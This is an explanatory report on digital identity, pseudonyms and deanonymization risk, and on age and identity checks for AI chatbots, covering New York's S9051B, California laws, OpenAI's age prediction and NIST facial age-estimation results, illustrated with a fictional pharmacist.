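# Identity and self-identification in AI systems: privacy, obfuscation and the risks of holding many identities

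## What identity, pseudonym and linking mean

A digital identity is the set of facts a computer system uses to recognize a person, such as a name, an email address, a date of birth, a face or the times they usually log in. Online services ask people to state or prove some of these facts, a practice known as self-identification, and people withhold some facts from some services. Companies that run chatbots increasingly want to know who their users are, or at least how old they are. AI also makes it easier to work out that two accounts belong to one person. Most of the vocabulary for discussing identity comes from privacy engineering and predates chatbots.

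Hanna is an imaginary hospital pharmacist who lives in a small American town. At work she uses a chatbot through her employer's account, under her full name. At home she uses the same chatbot as "Robin Vale", with an email address she made for the purpose, and asks it about her divorce. In the evenings she posts on a forum for people with epilepsy as "quietheron". Her employer does not know she has epilepsy, and she wants to keep it that way.

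### One person, several identities

*Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), written by internet standards engineers, defines an identity as any subset of a person's attributes that identifies the person within a given context, and states that people usually have several. An attribute is a property, such as being a pharmacist or having epilepsy. Hanna therefore has at least three identities, and the one on her passport is no truer than the others. *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010) defines a "complete identity" as the union of all a person's attributes in every setting, a list that nobody could write down.

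An identifier is a piece of data that refers to exactly one identity in its context. Hanna's staff number is one, and so is "quietheron" on the forum. Her name may not be one, since the hospital could employ two people who share it.

A pseudonym is a lasting name or account that is not publicly linked to the holder's legal identity. Pfitzmann and Hansen sort pseudonyms by how widely the holder reuses them. The holder uses a person pseudonym everywhere, so it comes to identify them much as a name would (their example is a mobile phone number). The holder uses a transaction pseudonym only once. Between these are pseudonyms for a single role or a single correspondent. Transaction pseudonyms protect best, but if Hanna used them on the forum, nobody there could recognize her from one week to the next, and she would have no reputation. If she also used "quietheron" on a gardening site and a job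 board, it would become more like a person pseudonym.

How well a pseudonym protects its holder also depends on who already knows her. "Robin Vale" hides Hanna from other people, but if she pays for the chatbot with her own card, the company can look her up. She is pseudonymous because she uses a substitute name, but she is not anonymous to the company. A person is anonymous only to an observer who cannot pick her out of a group of people, called the anonymity set.

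The set of people who could be quietheron is different for each observer. To a stranger who reads one post, she could be almost any English speaker with epilepsy. A moderator who sees her network address can place her in or near one town, and her sister may recognize her. Pfitzmann and Hansen assume an attacker who forgets nothing, so the set can shrink over time but cannot grow unless false information makes the attacker less certain.

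Linking is establishing that two accounts, records or visits belong to the same person, even if that person's name remains unknown. Someone who works out that Robin Vale and quietheron are one woman has learned that a woman with epilepsy is getting divorced, and any later clue about one account also applies to the other. Linking a pseudonym or an anonymized record to a real person is deanonymization. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the directions an attacker can take. A doxxer may start from an account and look for the name, a stalker starts from a name and looks for the hidden account, and someone building a profile joins one pseudonym to another. The labor involved used to protect most people from all of these attacks, but language models now do much of it.

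### Identifying, authenticating and proving a fact

Services often run together three checks that ask for different things.

Identification connects a user to a particular person. The *Glossary* of digital identity terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "identity proofing" for the formal process, in which a service collects evidence, confirms that it is genuine, and confirms that it belongs to the applicant. Strictly, only the last step is identity verification, but most companies use that term for the whole process, which is usually a photo of a document plus a live selfie.

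Authentication is the step at login where the user shows control of something that belongs with the account, such as a password or a phone. When Hanna logs in to the forum as quietheron, the login shows that she is probably the same person who logged in yesterday, but not who she is. Her work login is tied to her name only because the personnel department identified her when she was hired.

Proof of an attribute establishes one fact about a person without establishing others. Anthropic's age checks for its chatbot Claude work roughly this way. According to *Age assurance on Claude*, an outside firm called Yoti estimates the user's age from a selfie, reads an ID document or accepts an "over 18" attribute from its own app, and Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. Yoti still handles the selfie or the document, though it deletes them after the check. The firm that does the check can therefore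 learn much more about the user than the service does.

Mixing these up is a common and serious mistake. If a service needs to know only that Robin Vale is an adult but asks for her passport, it collects her name, birthplace and photograph unnecessarily.

### Why a few harmless details single someone out

Suppose quietheron has never given her name. Over two years of posts, she has mentioned her sex, her job as a pharmacist, the day and month of her birthday, and her town, which has 20,000 residents. Each detail fits many people.

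Such details are usually added up in bits. Each bit halves the number of people who could be the person described. Halving 8 billion people 33 times leaves one person (more exactly, log₂ of 8 billion is 32.9), so about 33 bits are enough to distinguish anybody alive. According to a primer by the digital-rights group EFF, a fact contributes −log₂ Pr(X = x) bits, where Pr(X = x) is the probability that the fact is true of a randomly chosen person. Sex contributes 1 bit, and a birthday without the year contributes log₂ 365, or 8.5 bits. If one resident in a thousand is a pharmacist, the sum for Hanna is as follows.

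| Detail in her posts | Share of people who fit | Bits | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | everyone | 0 | 8 billion |
| Lives in a town of 20,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 18.6 | 20,000 |
| Is a woman | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| Day and month of birth | 1 in 365 | 8.5 | 27 |
| Is a pharmacist | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | fewer than 1 |

The total is 38 bits, five more than are needed to identify one person. The town has about twenty pharmacists, ten of them women, and the chance that one of the other nine women shares Hanna's birthday is about one in forty.

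Adding bits this way assumes that the facts are independent, which they often are not. In EFF's example, a star sign adds nothing once the birthday is known. If only the month is known, and it is December, learning that the person is a Capricorn adds 1.63 bits, compared with 3.58 for someone about whom nothing is known. Averages can also hide how much is revealed about one person. In an example from Low Entropy's *Entropy and Privacy Analysis*, a system sorts 100 people into a group of 99 and a group of one. Revealing everyone's group reveals 0.08 bits per person on average, but it reveals 6.64 bits about the person alone in the second group, who loses all anonymity. A rare job or illness puts Hanna in that position.

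### How many people are unique

A quasi-identifier is a detail, like Hanna's birthday, that doesn't name anyone but narrows down who a person could be. The best-known measurement covers birth date, sex and ZIP code (the five-digit US postal code). John D. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* gives 29.7 bits of information for the three combined. The US population is between 2²⁸ and 2²⁹, so in theory the three should be nearly enough to identify any American.

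The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney tested this against the 1990 census in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000). She concluded that the three details likely made 87% of Americans (216 million of 248 million) unique. The figure was 53% with the town in place of the ZIP code, and 18% with the county.

Sweeney's 87% estimate is widely quoted in privacy research, but it is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, redid the estimate and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He could not explain the gap because he lacked details of Sweeney's methods, but he guessed that part of it came from the coarse age bands in the 1990 ZIP code data.

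Sweeney's counting rule looks like a large part of the answer. She split each ZIP code into age bands and compared the number of residents in a band with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. For ages 19 to 24 there are 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If no more than 4,380 people of that age lived in the ZIP code, she counted all of them as likely unique. But if 4,380 people were spread at random over those combinations, only about 37% would have one to themselves.

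Golle's method allows for this, so his figure is safer to use. If *n* people of the same sex and birth year live in a ZIP code, and birthdays fall evenly over the year, the expected number with a birthday no one else in the group shares is *n* × (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹. That gives 76 for 100 people, but only 134 for 365 people.

His other results are more useful to somebody like Hanna. With only the year of birth alongside sex and ZIP code, 0.2% of Americans are unique, and with year and month 4.2%. The median person under 50 who gives only the year shares the combination with about 200 people. But people who aren't unique can still be poorly hidden. Sex, full birth date and county single out 14.8% of the population, but they leave 43.6% in groups of five or fewer.

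To name someone whose record is unique, an attacker needs a second list that gives the same details alongside names. Sweeney bought one, the voter register of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?* recounts how she used a voter list to find the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of the state.

In a later trial, Sweeney's team looked at 1,130 volunteers who had put their genetic data online without names. About 579 of them had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that she named 241 of this group, or 42%, and that 97% of the names were right if nicknames counted as matches. The 42% is well below either estimate of uniqueness, presumably because many people aren't on any list that is easy to get. Hanna may be easier to identify, because her second list could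 be a public register of licensed pharmacists.

### The parties to an identity check

Suppose the chatbot company flags the Robin Vale account and asks for ID. Anthropic asks a small subset of Claude users for ID, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), and OpenAI may ask ChatGPT users for it. Hanna sees one upload screen, but there is a chain of parties behind it.

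| Party | Part in the check | What it may hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user (Hanna) | Shows her passport, takes a selfie | The passport |
| The credential issuer (the passport office) | Vouched for her name and birth date when it issued the passport | Her official record |
| The verification vendor | Examines the document and compares the faces | Images of both, and the result |
| The AI service, or "relying party" | Asks for the check and acts on the result | The result, next to Robin Vale's conversations |
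| The support contractor | Deals with appeals when the check goes wrong | Whatever Hanna attaches to her complaint, perhaps the passport again |
| The state | Can order the companies to hand over records | Whatever it obtains |

Anthropic's vendor is Persona. Anthropic's *Identity verification* states that Persona collects and holds the ID and selfie, while Anthropic is the data controller, meaning it sets the rules for how the data are used and how long they are kept. Contracts limit what Anthropic's partners may do with the data.

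The arrangement keeps passport images off the AI company's own systems. However, one firm knows Hanna's legal name, another knows what Robin Vale asked about her divorce, and a matching reference number is enough to link the two. Pfitzmann and Hansen use the term "identity broker" for a third party that knows who is behind a pseudonym and will reveal it under agreed conditions. In their scheme, the conditions are well defined in advance. Hanna gets a broker when she clicks "continue", and its conditions are in a privacy policy.

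### Two meanings of "many identities"

"Many identities" can mean the several accounts that Hanna has and wants to keep apart. Her danger is linking, and she has some control over it because she decides what quietheron posts. The phrase can also mean the identity data that the vendor holds on a great many people. A theft, a sale or a court order could expose that whole collection at once, and nothing Hanna does will prevent it. *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) raises a related worry that smaller AI firms, which face less scrutiny than OpenAI, might be tempted to turn age-check data into advertising revenue.

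The two dangers can also combine. If the epilepsy forum hires the same vendor as the chatbot company, and both ask for ID, the vendor will have the same passport on file for Robin Vale and quietheron. It can then link them with certainty, however careful Hanna has been about what she writes.

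## Deciding whether an AI service needs to know who its users are

If neither service asked for a passport, a vendor can't use one to link Robin Vale to quietheron. A service should therefore decide whether it needs to identify people before it chooses how. Four questions, taken in order, usually settle whether it does.

1. What harm does the service want to prevent, and could it do so by changing the product for everyone?
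2. Which fact about a user bears on that harm? It may be age, legal name, nationality, affiliation with an organization, or uniqueness (whether this person already has an account, or used to have one).
3. What is the weakest proof of that fact that would be good enough?
4. Who can't give that proof, or won't, and what happens to them?

A service that starts by hiring a verification vendor has picked its proof before it knows what it needs to prove.

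How strong the proof must be depends mostly on who would gain by lying. A fifteen-year-old who wants to use an adult chatbot gains by claiming to be thirty, so her claim is weak evidence of her age. If she admits to being fifteen, she gains nothing, and the service can believe her. The proof needed also depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. Letting a teenager use a chatbot that flatters her is a less serious failure than letting a poisoner use an unrestricted biology model.

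### Four purposes

| Purpose | Fact that matters | Weakest proof likely to do | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting minors | Whether the user is an adult | Her word, if she says she is a minor; otherwise a yes or no from an age check | Adults who look young, have no ID or refuse the check |
| Keeping out banned users | Whether this is the same person as before | A phone number or token good for one account | People who share a phone |
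| Restricting dangerous cyber or biology capabilities | Whether a legitimate organization stands behind the user | Confirmation from an organization that the service has vetted | Independent researchers |
| Auditing for bias | Which group the person belongs to | Her word | Nobody, if she may decline |

Preventing harm to minors only sometimes requires an age check. A chatbot shouldn't encourage suicide in adults either, so a company can train or filter out this behavior for everyone without asking anyone's age. Age matters when adults have a good reason to want something the company would keep from children, such as sexual fiction.

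Enforcing a ban intrudes on privacy more than checking age does, because the service has to remember people. It can check that Robin Vale is an adult and keep only the result. To recognize a banned user, it has to keep some record of him and compare every newcomer with it, which is a form of linking. Limiting new accounts or requiring a phone number may be enough to control spam. If a service does check passports, it can store a code computed from the passport number instead of the image, but it has to include a secret key in the computation. Otherwise, a thief could run all billion possible nine-digit numbers through the same computation in seconds and find the ones that match the stored codes. The service needs a banned user's legal name only if it intends to sue him or report him to the police.

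When an AI service offers cyberattack or biology capabilities, the people it most wants to stop have the strongest reason to lie, and a passport proves little because a criminal can have a genuine one. The service needs to know whether an accountable organization vouches for the user and the work. Anthropic takes this approach with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, while everyone else gets Fable, the same underlying model with strong safeguards in both fields.

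If an organization manages its own staff logins, an AI company can vet the organization once and doesn't need to keep copies of its employees' passports. The main risk is then a stolen or borrowed login, which may show up as work at odd hours or on subjects the organization doesn't study. A freelance security researcher has no organization to vouch for her, so a service that wants her as a customer needs another way to vet her, such as references or published work. Nationality matters only where sanctions or export-control law applies.

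### Asking about race, sex or disability

In a bias audit, a company asks people about themselves to check its own system. Suppose Hanna applies for a job at another hospital, which uses AI software to rank applicants. To find out whether the software marks down people with disabilities, an auditor has to know which applicants have one. The auditor needs Hanna's answer and her ranking, but not her name. The auditor can take her word for it as long as nobody who decides on hiring ever sees her answer, because she then has no reason to lie. Even then, she may prefer not to mention her epilepsy.

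Blank answers to a question about race can mislead an auditor. US agencies have long used a four-fifths rule of thumb, under which a group's selection rate is suspect if it is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. If 200 Black and 800 white applicants apply, and the software advances 60 of the Black applicants (30%) and 256 of the white applicants (32%), the ratio is 0.94, which passes. But if half the Black applicants leave the question blank, including 40 of the 60 who advanced, the auditor sees only 20 of 100 advancing. That is a rate of 20% and a ratio of 0.63, so the auditor reports a disparity that doesn't exist. Blanks can also hide a real one. An auditor should therefore report how many people declined to answer and calculate how much their answers could change the ratio.

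Not asking people about their race or sex can also reduce their privacy. US mortgage lenders have to ask applicants for both, but most other lenders generally aren't allowed to. Auditors checking credit cards or car loans for discrimination therefore often estimate race from surnames and addresses, which takes more identifying data than a voluntary question would and is less accurate.

European law treats race and health, though not sex, as especially sensitive data that organizations may use only on listed grounds. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act also lets providers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include most software for screening job applicants or scoring consumers' credit. Providers must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. They must also limit access to the sensitive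 data, keep it from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them and moving the permission into a new article that would also cover other AI systems and the companies that use them. Anyone planning an audit should confirm which text and date apply before collecting answers.

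### New York's S9051B

New York's legislators attached an age check to particular chatbot features rather than to chatbots as a whole. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. The text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". That seems to include general assistants as well as apps sold as companions, although Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no ruling or regulation settling this.

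Legislators exempted chatbots limited to a company's products or some other narrow task, and systems that a business uses internally. If Hanna's town were in New York, her hospital account would probably be exempt and the Robin Vale account would not.

The bill lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature. Four concern plainly harmful output:

- promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse
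- encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help
- sexually explicit material
- pursuing engagement at the expense of the chatbot's safety guardrails

Seven concern pretended companionship:

- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions
- claiming a relationship with the user or authority over her
- offering personal opinions or emotional appeals
- flattery
- raising the user's emotions unprompted
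- misleading minors about its being a machine
- anything similar that the attorney general adds by regulation

The twelfth is memory. The chatbot may not use what the user told it about her health or personal life more than twelve hours earlier, or in any previous session.

A company may provide these features to a user in New York only if she is not a "covered minor" and the company has used a permitted method to determine that. A covered minor is a user whom the company actually knows to be under 18.

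In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo opposing an earlier draft, the Business Council, an employers' group, objected that a standard of actual knowledge contradicts a duty to check everyone. The law firm Fox Rothschild described the result as a shift of the burden toward active age checks, and this seems the better reading. Under the knowledge standard alone, a company would do best never to ask users their age. The duty to use a permitted method removes that advantage, and the knowledge standard probably protects a company that uses such a method in good faith and still gets a user's age wrong.

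| User of a covered chatbot | May the company provide the listed features? |
|---|---|
| Is in New York and says she is 15 | No, and the company can take her word for it |
| Is in New York, says she is 30 and offers no proof | No |
| Is in New York, and a permitted method shows she is an adult | Yes |
| Is 17 and in New York, but a permitted method mistakes her for an adult | Probably, until the company learns her age |
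| Is in New York and refuses every check | No, but it can serve her without them |
| Is in New Jersey | Yes, as far as this law is concerned |

The last row means that the company also needs to know roughly where the user is, which it would usually get from her network address. Under the bill, a company can avoid age checks altogether by removing the listed features for everyone in New York. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, reported that companies must verify ages from 1 January, but this applies only to companies that keep the features.

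The bill sets fallback rules for companies that check users' ages, which apply while the attorney general's rules are not in effect. The method must reasonably guard against cheating and keep little data. A company may accept a user's word about their age only if they say they are a minor. It must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the company.

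Press reports described that last condition as guaranteeing an option without ID. LaCasse, for instance, wrote in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that one method must not rely on government-issued identification. The law's text is looser. A company could arguably comply by letting users either upload a passport to the company or have an outside vendor check it and return only a pass or a fail, even though somebody with no passport or license could use neither method.

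The fallback may not last long. New York's attorney general has issued age-check rules under an earlier state law on social media feeds, and S9051B refers companies to that law for permitted methods. According to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), those rules take effect on 25 January 2027, 24 days after S9051B. They allow age estimates from a face or voice, inferences from verified information such as an email address, and official ID. An accredited outside tester must certify each method every year against maximum error rates. S9051B is unclear on whether the duty to offer more than one method ends when those rules take effect or continues until the attorney general writes rules for chatbots.

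The duty to delete has no such time limit. A company must delete what it collected for the age check immediately after the attempt, unless another state or federal law requires it to keep something. It may not use the data for any other purpose, so it can't reuse Robin Vale's selfie to look for banned users. It is unclear whether "information collected" includes the result. A company would be wise to keep only a record that a check took place, because without one it couldn't show that it had complied and would have to check Vale again at every visit.

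Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, surrender of profits and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The bill does not define a violation as one message, one user or one feature, so the possible size of a penalty is still unclear. If each unchecked user counted as one violation, the penalty for a thousand users could reach $25 million. Terms of service that waive or shift liability are void. The draft that the Business Council opposed would also have let injured users sue for punitive damages and barred chatbots from using "I" and "me", but legislators dropped both provisions.

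The terms could still change. Bot Mutiny noted an approval memo on the Senate's page for the bill and cited one news report of a June 2027 start. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it in the next session, and such a deal would explain the report. But the bill itself and the accounts by Yanes, by LaCasse and by Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, all give 1 January 2027, so companies should plan for that date.

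### California's laws and the suits against OpenAI

California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires an app to request a user's age bracket from the operating system or app store when the user downloads and launches it, according to a bill digest published by CalMatters. The Record's *California enacts age verification chatbot laws* reported that the law, passed in 2025, does not require photo ID. Companies can be fined up to $7,500 per affected child, but they are not liable for mistakes if they make an effort to comply.

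California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed 13 child-safety bills in September 2026, according to MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). DanvilleSanRamon reported that one of them expands and revises the state's age-checking rules. Under another, SB 1119, from July 2027 a company must complete a documented assessment of the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. Independent auditors will check compliance. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, pointed out that SB 1119 generally requires "reasonable measures" against harmful behavior, so when something goes wrong a company can point to the process it followed. New York's law has no equivalent standard and may apply to a single bad reply.

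California requires less proof than New York. An app receives an age bracket, not a birth date, and a family can deal with the question once instead of at every service. California's approach also relies more on the phone. If Hanna lent hers to a niece, the chatbot would receive Hanna's age bracket. In New York the company bears the consequences of weak proof, so it has reason to ask for more than the law requires.

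Lawsuits put pressure on companies without prescribing any check. Levy reported that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults in breach of consumer protection law. Florida had sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). A company facing such claims has good reason to find out which of its users are children. Unlike S9051B, the suits do not themselves require it to offer a choice of methods of checking or to delete the data it collects. Legislators who dislike identity checks may therefore get more of them if they leave the subject to the courts.

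### The case against mandatory checks

More than 400 security researchers have signed an open letter against age checkpoints, which they expect to do more harm than good even when designed with care for privacy. EFF, which shares their view, reported that a primary concern was a single point of failure. A service can't identify children without checking everyone, so every adult has to prove their age too, and whoever issues the proofs becomes a target for hackers. A government could also press the issuer to cut off a person it dislikes. EFF thinks that even zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that someone is over 18 and nothing else, don't solve this problem, because someone must still issue the proof.

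The argument applies most directly to a central system, such as the age-check app that the European Union is introducing. New York has no central issuer, and its deletion rule would leave little data to steal. But users can't see whether a company has deleted their data, and if most chatbot companies hire the same two or three vendors, those vendors will together resemble a central system.

A second worry is that people will stop asking questions if they have to identify themselves first. Hanna invented Robin Vale to ask about her divorce, and a request for her passport might have ended the conversation. S9051B is milder than laws that shut out unverified visitors, since she could refuse and carry on with a reduced chatbot, but the reduction could still hurt her. Brinsa relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection. A child mentions a peanut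 allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar with peanuts in it, and the chatbot may be barred from using the earlier conversation to warn the child. An adult who has declined the age check is in the same position. If Robin Vale had mentioned her epilepsy on Monday, the chatbot might be unable to consider it when she asked about a cold remedy on Wednesday, and some cold remedies make seizures more likely.

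The trade group CCIA (2026) asked legislators to limit the bill to children under 13, arguing that a 16-year-old researching a school project uses the internet differently from a 7-year-old playing games. But legislators were moved by cases that this limit would have excluded. LaCasse reported that at the signing, Hochul read from the letter of a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot.

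Supporters also say that protection and privacy are compatible. In the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduces bill*, James Steyer, the head of the child-safety group Common Sense Media, calls for "strong, privacy-protective age assurance". The bill's deletion rule and choice of methods address part of the researchers' complaint, but not their objection to checkpoints themselves. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill, reported that more than 20 organizations and over 300 New York mental health practitioners had endorsed it.

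Supporters of age checks cite figures on how many young people use chatbots. In a Common Sense Media survey that Yanes reported, 72% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion and 52% did so regularly. A RAND study found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had turned to chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. These figures are a good reason to make chatbots safer for the young, but they do not show how much more harm an age check would prevent than making the same changes for everybody. That comparison matters most for the features adults would miss least, such as flattery and emotional appeals. Memory is harder to decide on because adults want it, but it also lets a chatbot seem to know a lonely teenager.

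## Checking age and identity: declarations, predictions, faces and documents

A service that wants to know a user's age or identity can ask her, guess from her behavior, estimate her age from her face, or examine a document and match it to her face. Each method collects more about her than the one before. Services often use them in sequence, so that most users see only the least intrusive check and those who fail it go on to a more intrusive one.

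### Asking the user

The least intrusive check is a box to tick or a field for a date of birth. The service compares the answer with its cutoff but doesn't verify that the answer is true. Most of the errors are children passing as adults. A child who enters 2012 and is refused can go back and enter 2002, so a careful service doesn't reveal the cutoff or let the user change the first answer.

Some adults also lie about their birthday to protect their privacy. Hanna has posted hers on the epilepsy forum as quietheron, so she would be sensible to give a different one as Robin Vale.

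A user's stated age still counts when it goes against their own interest. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), people who say they are under 18 when they sign up for ChatGPT automatically get the teenage safeguards. The company treats a claim to be older as one clue among several.

### Predicting age from behavior

Behavioral prediction estimates age from data the service already has. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists the general topics a person talks about, how and when they use ChatGPT, including the time of day, and how long the account has existed. A model combines these signals to estimate whether the account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI began rolling out the system in January 2026. When the model isn't confident or has too little information, the account gets the safer version of ChatGPT.

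That version is now ChatGPT for Teens, which has extra limits on graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual or romantic roleplay and extreme dieting. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), the chatbot also avoids romantic language and any suggestion that it has feelings. OpenAI repeats its age predictions, so an account can move to this version after years as an adult account. The user keeps the account and gets an email and a prompt to verify her age. She can ignore the prompt and keep using ChatGPT with the limits, but OpenAI also sends some users a separate notice that requires verification.

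An adult who objects can appeal through Persona, the verification vendor. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, as it may in Italy. The ID must show the person's full name, date of birth and photograph, but they can cover the document number. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days of the check. Once the person is verified, OpenAI stops running predictions on the account, so adults willing to submit a selfie or ID can also use verification to opt out of the profiling.

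OpenAI never receives the image, but it does receive a date of birth or an age prediction. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*, written during the rollout, described the result as a yes or no, which would reveal much less. If 92% of account holders are adults, learning that one of them is an adult conveys 0.12 bits. A full date of birth conveys nearly 15, and combined with sex and ZIP code it uniquely identifies most Americans. If Persona gives Hanna the choice, a selfie would be better for her, because it yields an age estimate and no name.

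The ways to evade age prediction are mostly social. A teenager can use a parent's account, which has an adult's history, or avoid subjects and hours that suggest school. Adults can also be flagged as minors for ordinary behaviour. TechRadar noted that newer accounts and late-night use could trigger the flag, and found long-standing paying subscribers in teen mode. The Robin Vale account is new and asks about a divorce late in the evening, and those questions could as easily come from a divorcing woman's teenage daughter.

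Only one error rate for the predictor has become public. Sherwood News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the predictor classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. The figure emerged in a dispute over a planned "adult mode", which OpenAI's mental health advisers unanimously opposed and the company then delayed. OpenAI's own accounts of the system don't give this rate or the rate at which adults are classed as minors.

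### How many of the flagged are adults

The missing number matters because adults greatly outnumber minors on most services. As an illustration, a service might have 1,000,000 accounts, 8% of them held by minors, and a model that flags 95% of the minors and 5% of the adults. These figures do not describe ChatGPT.

| | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 80,000 | 920,000 |
| Flagged | 76,000 | 46,000 |
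| Not flagged | 4,000 | 874,000 |

The model flags 122,000 accounts, and 46,000 of them, or 38%, belong to adults who must show a face or an ID or accept the limits. That is a poor result for a model that sounds 95% accurate. In general, if *p* is the share of minors, *d* the share of minors flagged and *f* the share of adults flagged, the adult share of the flagged group is *f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*). If 2% of accounts belonged to minors instead of 8%, 72% of the accounts flagged by the same model would belong to adults.

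With the reported figure for ChatGPT in place of 95%, the model misses 12% of minors, which leaves 9,600 children in the adult version and changes the adult share only to about 40%. The adult share depends far more on *f*, which nobody outside OpenAI knows.

A company can't calculate *f* from its appeals either. Suppose 20,000 of the 46,000 adults appeal and pass, while the others stay in teen mode or leave. The company would count 20,000 mistakes among 920,000 adults and report a false-flag rate of 2.2%, less than half the true rate. The people missing from that count include those who care most about privacy. One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar promised to cancel the subscription and delete the account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. The company could get a better estimate by offering a random sample of account holders, flagged or not, a reward for proving their age, though some would still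 refuse.

In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*, OpenAI called the ID request "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthy tradeoff. Whether it is worthy depends on how much the teen version benefits the 76,000, and on how many of the 46,000 would have used the adult features at all.

### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation uses one photograph or a short video. Developers train a model on faces of known age, and the model then estimates the age of a new face. It doesn't need to identify the person, and the service can delete the image straight away. Face recognition instead compares two images to decide whether they show the same person, so it needs a reference image, such as a passport photo.

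The model's age estimates are typically off by two or three years, so a threshold of 18 would let through many 17-year-olds. Services therefore set a higher threshold, as shops do when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for ID. People the model estimates to be 25 or over pass, and everyone else has to prove their age some other way.

The main independent measurements come from NIST. For *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, which they have since updated repeatedly, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) ran developers' algorithms on about eleven million official photographs: visa pictures, police mugshots, webcam shots of travelers at the US border, and portraits from immigration offices. On the visa photographs, the best average error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 a decade later. The August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms, and four of them show the range. The figures for 17-year-olds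 are averages over both sexes and six regions of birth. Those for adults give each age from 18 to 71 equal weight.

| Algorithm | 17-year-olds who pass at 25 | 17-year-olds who pass at 28 | Adults turned back at 25 | Adults turned back at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 2.4% | 0.5% | 12.6% | 19.0% |
| Idemia (its second entry) | 1.9% | 0.7% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Yoti (its third entry) | 6.7% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 15.2% |
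| Hangzhuo AIlu | 52.2% | 26.3% | 4.8% | 10.7% |

Most of the adults turned back are rejected because the bar is set at 25, not because the software estimates age badly. A perfect estimator would still turn back everyone from 18 to 24, which is seven of the 54 ages, or 13%. Regula's and Idemia's algorithms are already close to that. A chatbot with mostly young users would turn back a much larger share of adults, since Yoti's algorithm passes only 8.7% of 18-year-olds and 24% of 20-year-olds.

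Yoti gets its lower figure for adults by letting more 17-year-olds through. Raising its threshold to 28 gives 1.9% and 15.2%, almost what Idemia gets at 25, so comparing the two at a single threshold exaggerates the difference between them. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the latest rankings still shift with the threshold, the weight given to each age, the demographic group and the image resolution.

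The errors also differ by sex. At an age threshold of 25, 30 of the 33 algorithms passed girls aged 14 to 17 more often than boys the same age. Yoti's passed 5.6% of the girls and 0.8% of the boys. Region of birth, which Hanaoka and colleagues used as a stand-in for ethnicity, widens the gap for some algorithms and hardly affects others. Here are the shares of 17-year-olds who passed at the threshold of 25.

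| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (second entry) | 3% | 1.3% | 3% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Regula | 7% | 1.3% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Yoti (third entry) | 11% | 12% | 5% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Innovatrics (second entry) | 17% | 1.4% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |

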